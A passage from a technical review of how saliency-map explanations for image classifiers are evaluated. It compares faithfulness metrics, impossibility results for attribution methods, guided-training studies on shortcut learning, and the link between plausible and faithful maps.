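f_A(x_α) − f_B(x_α)

Here x_α is the image without its top fraction α of pixels, and f_A and f_B are the probabilities of the two classes. Removing evidence for B should keep A well ahead. But the formula doesn't subtract A's original lead, so images on which the network was already confident will tend to get higher scores.

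In the researchers' experiments, the new question hardly changed the ranking of the methods. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, Iterated Integrated Attributions (IIA) ranked first on both deletion and the contrastive metric, followed by Grad-CAM and Score-CAM, with Integrated Gradients and SHAP last. The researchers adapted the methods to each question, which may have helped keep the ranking stable.

IIA ranked only third on CDROP, an older contrastive metric. Elisha and colleagues take this as a sign that CDROP is flawed, because they consider IIA's maps focused and contrastive. That reasoning is circular unless independent evidence establishes that IIA is better, and three of the four researchers helped develop IIA.

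The taxonomy is a sensible guide to choosing a metric, but it can't explain all the disagreement. Deletion and ROAD both evaluate explanations as answers to "why a husky?", yet they rank the methods in LATEC very differently.

### Do the metrics share a single best explanation?

In *DeepFaith*, Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025) take the opposite view and argue that ten common faithfulness metrics have the same optimum. When a tester removes different sets of patches, the total saliency of each set I, Σ sⱼ, can be correlated with the measured effect on the prediction, Δ(I). According to their proposition, a way of assigning saliency that maximizes this correlation for every image and every collection of sets also gets the best possible score on four metrics that use such correlations.

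They also prove that ranking the patches by the same saliency values is optimal for six metrics based on removal order, including deletion and insertion. The proof requires all the metrics to use matching measures of effect. It also requires deletion and insertion to use the same replacement value, which in practice they often don't.

The main problem is that the proposition assumes the ideal saliency values exist. Guo and colleagues write that they establish this, but their proof only derives what would follow. For the husky, no such values exist:

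1. Removing the eyes lowers the confidence by 0.4, and removing the coat lowers it by 0.1. The eyes must therefore have more saliency than the coat.
2. Removing the eyes and ears lowers it by 0.4, and removing the coat and ears lowers it by 0.7. The coat and ears together must therefore have more saliency than the eyes and ears together.
3. The ears appear in both totals, so the coat must have more saliency than the eyes, which contradicts step 1.

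The theorem therefore applies only when patches don't interact in this way. Neural networks combine evidence from many parts of an image, so such interactions are probably common.

Guo and colleagues also trained a network to produce maps that approximate the supposed optimum. On ImageNet, it had the best average rank across the ten metrics of 15 methods for each of the three classifiers they tested, but those averages were between 3.3 and 4.4. A map that was optimal on every metric would average 1. The network may have fallen short because its training was imperfect or because the metrics have no shared optimum. Guo and colleagues also used the ten metrics to select training examples, which gave their method an advantage in the comparison.

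### What attribution scores can't reveal

Some limits apply to the explanation methods themselves, whichever metric a tester uses. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, studied methods with two properties:

- Completeness: the values add up to the difference between the model's output for the image and its average output for the baseline.
- Linearity: if the model simply adds up separate contributions from each feature, a feature's value depends only on its own contribution.

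Integrated Gradients and SHAP have both.

For example, suppose a model takes one pixel as input, and its score is 0.1 when the pixel is black and 0.7 at the pixel's actual brightness. With black as the baseline, completeness requires the pixel's attribution to be 0.6, whatever the score does in between. At the actual brightness, the score may still be rising or may already be falling after a peak. The attribution is 0.6 in both cases, so a user can't tell from it whether making the pixel slightly brighter would raise or lower the score. Linearity extends the problem to models that add up contributions from many pixels.

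Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for a sufficiently varied class of models, no rule based only on such values is guaranteed to beat random guessing about how the model responds to small changes in a feature of the given image. Someone who ignores the explanation and answers "yes" with probability p will be right with probability p when the answer is yes and 1 − p when it is no. No rule that uses the values can guarantee a better pair of probabilities across all the models in the class.

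The theorem has three main conditions. The feature must be able to vary continuously around its current value, the baseline must include values outside that neighbourhood, and the models must be flexible enough to behave differently inside and outside it. Ordinary neural networks usually meet the last condition, but linear models don't. The theorem doesn't cover plain gradients, which do describe how a model responds to very small changes.

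It is a worst-case result, so it doesn't prove that Integrated Gradients misleads on any particular trained network. But Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures on average in experiments on eight datasets of tables and images. They recommend stating the question first and then querying the model directly. For example, to test whether a classifier uses a watermark on an X-ray, a tester can alter the watermark many times and record the output.

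A complete method may therefore do well on a metric that replaces pixels with the baseline and badly on one that changes them slightly. The two metrics would be measuring the model's behaviour at different distances from the original image.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of another limit. When features are strongly correlated, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete, where "complete" now means that it orders every pair of features. The proof relies on the fact that equally good models can depend on different features. If two neighbouring pixels carry nearly the same information, a network may rely more on the left pixel after one training run and more on the right after another. A faithful ranking has to change with the network, so it would score worse on a benchmark that rewards identical rankings after retraining.

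## Are plausible explanations also faithful?

A saliency map can be plausible without being faithful, but if the two properties tend to rise together, a quick comparison with a reference mask could partly replace a faithfulness test. Researchers have tested whether they do with guided training, which uses masks to teach a network to rely on the marked region. If the network's maps then match the masks, it may have learned to use the evidence in that region, or only to produce better-looking maps.

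### Early results from guided training

In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) trained networks to detect enlarged hearts and pneumonia in chest X-rays. They built a shortcut into each task. In the heart task, 90% of the ill patients in the training set came from one of two image collections. In the pneumonia task, 90% had been X-rayed from the same direction. The test sets reversed both patterns, so a network that relied on the shortcut would do badly.

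The table compares standard training with three ways of using the masks. GradMask penalises gradients outside the mask. ActDiff penalises differences between the network's internal features for the intact image and for a copy scrambled outside the mask. The last method trains on the scrambled copies. AUC is the probability that the network scores a random ill patient above a random healthy one, so 0.5 is chance.

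| Training | Heart: AUC | Heart: overlap with mask | Pneumonia: AUC | Pneumonia: overlap with mask |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| Scrambled surroundings | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |

On pneumonia, GradMask had the most plausible maps but did no better than guessing. ActDiff gave the best diagnoses, though its maps were slightly less plausible than those from standard training. Viviano and colleagues also tested a synthetic task, counting crosses in images with a misleading box in the corner. Overlap and accuracy rose together on that task but not on the X-rays.

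*VisFIS* (Ying, Hase and Bansal, 2022) combined four guided-training objectives in networks that answer questions about pictures. On the rendered scenes of CLEVR-XAI, this raised accuracy from 36.8% to 43.8% on questions whose mix of answers differed from the training set's. But the plausibility of the maps, measured as rank correlation with the human reference, fell from 0.29 to 0.23.

### The 2026 shortcut study

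Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, tested the same four objectives on image classifiers, and measured the network's behaviour separately from its explanations. They pasted clothing items from Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small grey pictures, onto photographs from CIFAR-10. The network had to name the item, and the researchers added one of three shortcuts:

- a coloured square in the top-left corner
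- a type of background that matched the item, such as one kind of scene for most shirts
- a colour tint over the whole image.

The shortcut matched the correct label in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images. With ten classes, a random shortcut would match in about 10%. Each version of the dataset had 20,000 training images, and a further version had no shortcut. The researchers trained a ResNet18 from scratch and fine-tuned a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet.

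Each objective adds a penalty, multiplied by a weight λ, to the usual classification loss. Two objectives change the network's input images, and two constrain its saliency map. The researchers used the plain gradient as the saliency map.

| Objective | Acts on | What the network has to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sufficiency | Image | Name the item when the mean colour replaces everything else |
| Uncertainty | Image | Give all ten labels equal probability when a disc covers the item |
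| Invariance | Saliency map | Keep saliency outside the item low |
| Alignment | Saliency map | Produce a map with a high cosine similarity to the item's mask |

For example, if 70% of a map's saliency falls on the item, the Invariance penalty is 0.3. The researchers also tried all four objectives together.

They measured four outcomes. The first was accuracy on test images with random shortcuts. The second was reliance on the item, which they calculated without using any explanation, as accuracy on images that show only the item minus accuracy on images that show only the shortcut. For plausibility, they measured the share of saliency on the item for six explanation methods: the gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients, occlusion, LIME and SHAP.

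For faithfulness they used the Decaying Degradation Score (DDS), a removal test that compares two orders of removal:

DDS = Σᵢ (Lᵢ − Mᵢ) × ((n − i + 1)/n)³

Here Mᵢ is 1 if the network still predicts its original label after i steps of removing pixels, starting with the most salient, and 0 if not. Lᵢ is defined the same way, but starting with the least salient pixels, and n is the number of steps. A faithful map should make M fall to 0 early while L stays at 1. The cubed factor gives the early steps most of the weight. With four steps, the weights are 1, 0.42, 0.13 and 0.02.

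### What changed and what didn't

Training on the item alone (Sufficiency) changed the networks' behaviour most effectively. It raised accuracy by up to 4.8 percentage points on average and made the networks rely more on the item. The two objectives that constrain the map improved the maps most, raising the share of saliency on the item by up to 14 points on average, but they raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points. The accuracy figures are probably a little optimistic for both kinds of objective, because the researchers chose each λ by its accuracy on the random-shortcut test.

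Sufficiency helped most when the shortcut was strong and easy to separate from the item. Accuracy hardly changed when there was no shortcut. Sufficiency also helped less with the colour tint, because a tinted shirt is still tinted after it is cut out of the image. A map that highlighted the shirt could therefore be faithful without revealing the tint, as with the compression artefacts in Hoffmann and colleagues' experiment.

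Neither group of objectives reliably improved faithfulness. Invariance and Alignment raised the DDS of some gradient-based maps, though less consistently than they raised plausibility. Sufficiency often lowered DDS for the ResNet18. When the background matched the label in 95% of training images, Sufficiency improved accuracy and reliance on the item, but DDS fell for all six explanation methods. The vision transformer's scores improved more often, partly because they started lower, but no objective was consistently best.

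### How a map can move further than the model

In a different setting, where a coloured square matched the label 95% of the time, the ResNet18 trained on all four objectives was more accurate on random shortcuts, relied more on the item, and had much more plausible maps. But DDS again fell across the explanation methods. Dembinsky and colleagues think that training shifted the maps towards the item more than it shifted the network itself. The network still responded to the square to some extent, and the new maps understated this. The original maps looked wrong because they highlighted the square, but they were accurate, since the original network relied on it.

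This can happen in one way when the evidence has already saturated the score, because the gradient there can be zero. Suppose the square adds 6 × min(1, 2c) points to the score for "shirt", where c is the strength of its colour, from 0 (absent) to 1 (as it appears in the image). Between c = 0.5 and c = 1 the contribution stays at 6, so the gradient at the square is zero. All of the saliency can then fall on the shirt, and the Invariance penalty is also zero, but removing the square would still lower the score by 6 points. Training that penalises the gradient can therefore succeed by flattening the network's response near the real image, even if the score still depends on the square.

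This is probably only part of the explanation. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients all the way from the baseline, so it would still highlight the square in this example. In the experiments, however, its maps moved towards the item much as the plain gradient's did. Occlusion, LIME and SHAP, which remove whole regions, showed weaker and less consistent gains, as one would expect if the networks had changed somewhat, but less than the gradient maps suggested.

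Training can instead penalise the model's response to larger changes. *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (2023) assumes that an ideal model should withstand changes to irrelevant features. One of its methods searches for the most damaging change outside the human-marked region and trains the network to resist it, much as the spatial misalignment benchmark attacks the pixels outside an activation box. The paper reports that this training complements constraints on the saliency map.

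Comparing DDS before and after training is also problematic, because the score depends on the network as well as the map. Suppose one network relies on a tiny square and changes its answer at the first of 20 removal steps. A perfect map of this network scores about 5.5, the maximum. Another network recognises a shirt from its overall shape and keeps its answer until the third step, so a perfect map of it scores only about 3.7. Guided training that replaced the first network with the second would lower DDS by a third without making any map less faithful. This could explain some of the reported falls. Comparing each map with a random ranking and with the best ranking that can be found for the same network would help to separate changes in the network from changes in the maps' faithfulness. Dembinsky and colleagues also call for more work on whether removal tests suit networks that have had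 guided training.

Earlier work cited by Dembinsky and colleagues found that people can also deliberately manipulate saliency maps without proportionately changing what the network does. A plausible map is therefore particularly weak evidence when it comes from someone with a reason to make the network look good.

### When plausibility and faithfulness rise together

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Human Attention-Guided Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Computer Vision Models*, learned how to weight and smooth Grad-CAM's components so that the resulting maps resembled records of where people looked. Their method has only eight adjustable parameters. It leaves the networks unchanged, so any change in the removal scores must come from the maps.

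For two image classifiers, the new maps were more plausible but slightly less faithful in most comparisons. For two object detectors, which find and label the vehicles in a driving scene, the maps were both more plausible and more faithful, except on the deletion score for one detector, Faster R-CNN. The researchers consider that score unreliable because the network's maps are so fragmented.

Before training anything, Liu and colleagues used the eye-tracking records as saliency maps. These maps scored worse than Grad-CAM on both deletion and insertion for the classifiers, but mostly scored better than the existing methods on insertion for the detectors, even though the participants knew nothing about how the detectors worked. The researchers infer that people and detectors use similar information to find vehicles, while people and classifiers differ more. That seems reasonable, since a detector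 has to locate each vehicle, and much of the evidence for its location must lie on or near it.

However, the existing maps for the detectors were noisy and left a lot of room for improvement. Some of the gain may have come from smoothing, which can raise removal scores by itself, as Song and colleagues found with ROAR and ROAD. For individual images, plausibility was also only weakly correlated with the insertion score (0.09 for one detector and 0.18 for the other) and not significantly correlated with the deletion score for either detector.

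More recent work on guided training has also improved both plausibility and faithfulness. In *CAMAL*, Hundal, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained six networks to classify breast ultrasound scans, pets and flowers. Their method adds λ(β − α) to the loss, where α is the average Grad-CAM value inside the object's mask and β is the average outside it. Their networks had a 39% smaller area under the deletion curve and a 35% larger area under the insertion curve than networks guided by rougher regions from CLIP. Lower confidence would shrink both areas, so it can't explain the larger insertion area. They also report similar gains over networks trained without guidance. Average accuracy was higher than without guidance in 16 of the 18 combinations of network and dataset, though not always significantly.

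These results are consistent with the shortcut study. Hundal and colleagues didn't plant a shortcut, and most of the evidence for a breed of cat or a species of flower is probably on the animal or the flower, so guidance moves the map towards evidence that is useful for classification anyway. In the shortcut study, the network could easily use the planted shortcut instead.

*Saliency-R1* (2026) trains a vision-language model, which answers questions about images in text, by rewarding it for saliency maps that match the relevant region. To check the model's behaviour more directly, the researchers added noise to the images. The trained model lost more accuracy than the original when the noise was in the foreground, and less when it was in the background. This shows, without relying on the maps, that the trained model depends more on the foreground than the original did.

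### When plausibility is fair evidence of faithfulness

A low plausibility score can mean that the explanation is unfaithful or that the model used evidence people don't expect. In *GLIMPSE* (2025), for example, a vision-language model answered correctly while its map highlighted the surface and lines of a court, not the players people had looked at. According to *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022), a faithful explanation will also be plausible if the model uses the expected evidence. In that case, a mismatch with the mask is a reason to doubt the explanation.

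Plausibility is fair evidence of faithfulness when a tester already knows, from something other than the explanation, that the model relies on the region in the mask. The tester can find this out by using item-only and shortcut-only images, as in the 2026 study, or by altering the surroundings and confirming that the prediction stays the same. Training the network or the explanation method to match such masks makes the evidence much weaker, because the training is meant to produce a match.

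Even when the tester knows what the model uses, an unfaithful map may match the mask by chance. Suppose a classifier is known to rely on the lesion, and a faithful map would highlight the lesion in 90 of 100 photographs. If most of the lesions are near the middle, a fixed blob in the centre might cover 80 of them. A match would then be only 90/80, or about 1.1, times as likely from the faithful map as from the blob, which makes it very weak evidence that a map is faithful. If the lesions are scattered and the blob covers only 10, a match is nine times as likely from the faithful map. The best images for this kind of test are therefore ones where edge detectors and central blobs would miss the evidence.

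Plausibility can also help people judge whether a prediction is right, but only if the explanation is faithful. Ying and colleagues examined four million predictions on CLEVR-XAI. Among the most faithful explanations, the model was right about 90% of the time when the explanation was as plausible as possible and about 12.5% when it was as implausible as possible. Among unfaithful explanations, plausibility was almost unrelated to accuracy. Users therefore have to establish that a map is faithful before using its plausibility to catch mistakes.

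### Do people need plausible explanations?

Some researchers argue that faithfulness is the wrong priority for ordinary users. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) reports that users found technical explanations unintelligible even when they were correct, and never asked how the algorithm worked. It suggests that explanations may serve people better if they make sense in context and leave out much of the algorithmic detail. *ExSum* (2022) argues more narrowly that when two explanations are equally correct, the one closer to human expectations may be preferable because it is easier to understand.

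The narrower claim is hard to object to. A faithful map that nobody can interpret doesn't help anyone, and choosing the clearer of two equally faithful maps sacrifices no faithfulness. But it is hard to know whether two maps are equally faithful, because the available metrics often disagree.

The broader claim is riskier, because a plausible but unfaithful explanation can hide an error from someone like the judge in Jacovi and Goldberg's example. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) goes further and treats the pursuit of plausibility as an ethical issue, since people also use plausible explanations to justify and persuade. Liu and colleagues found some support for this worry in a later version of the human-attention study. Their guided maps increased users' trust both for object detectors, where faithfulness had improved, and for image classifiers, where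 it had worsened.

Plausible maps would still have some practical value if they helped people make better decisions. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, tested this with 320 lay users, who had to decide whether a classifier's label was correct. Everyone saw the image, the label and the classifier's confidence. Some also saw a saliency map, and others saw the three most similar training images from the predicted class. One type of map came from a program that finds the most eye-catching object in a picture without using the classifier. The table gives users' average accuracy on a mix of ordinary images and images altered to fool the classifier.

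| Shown with the confidence score | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing else | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Eye-catching object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

Grad-CAM made about as little difference as the map that didn't use the classifier. Similar training images helped on ImageNet but reduced accuracy on dog breeds, possibly because lay users couldn't tell two similar breeds apart.

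Nguyen and colleagues then tested whether the usual plausibility scores (the pointing game, overlap and a related localisation score) predicted users' accuracy on the same images. The highest correlation was 0.22, for overlap with Grad-CAM maps on ImageNet. For dog breeds, and for Extremal Perturbation on both datasets, the correlations were between −0.12 and 0.07.

This comparison used only images that the classifier had labelled correctly. Well-placed maps did little to help people accept those labels, but the comparison didn't test whether such maps help people reject wrong ones. Chapagai and colleagues' 2026 X-ray study included false alarms, where the model's confidence was a better guide to errors than the plausibility of its maps.
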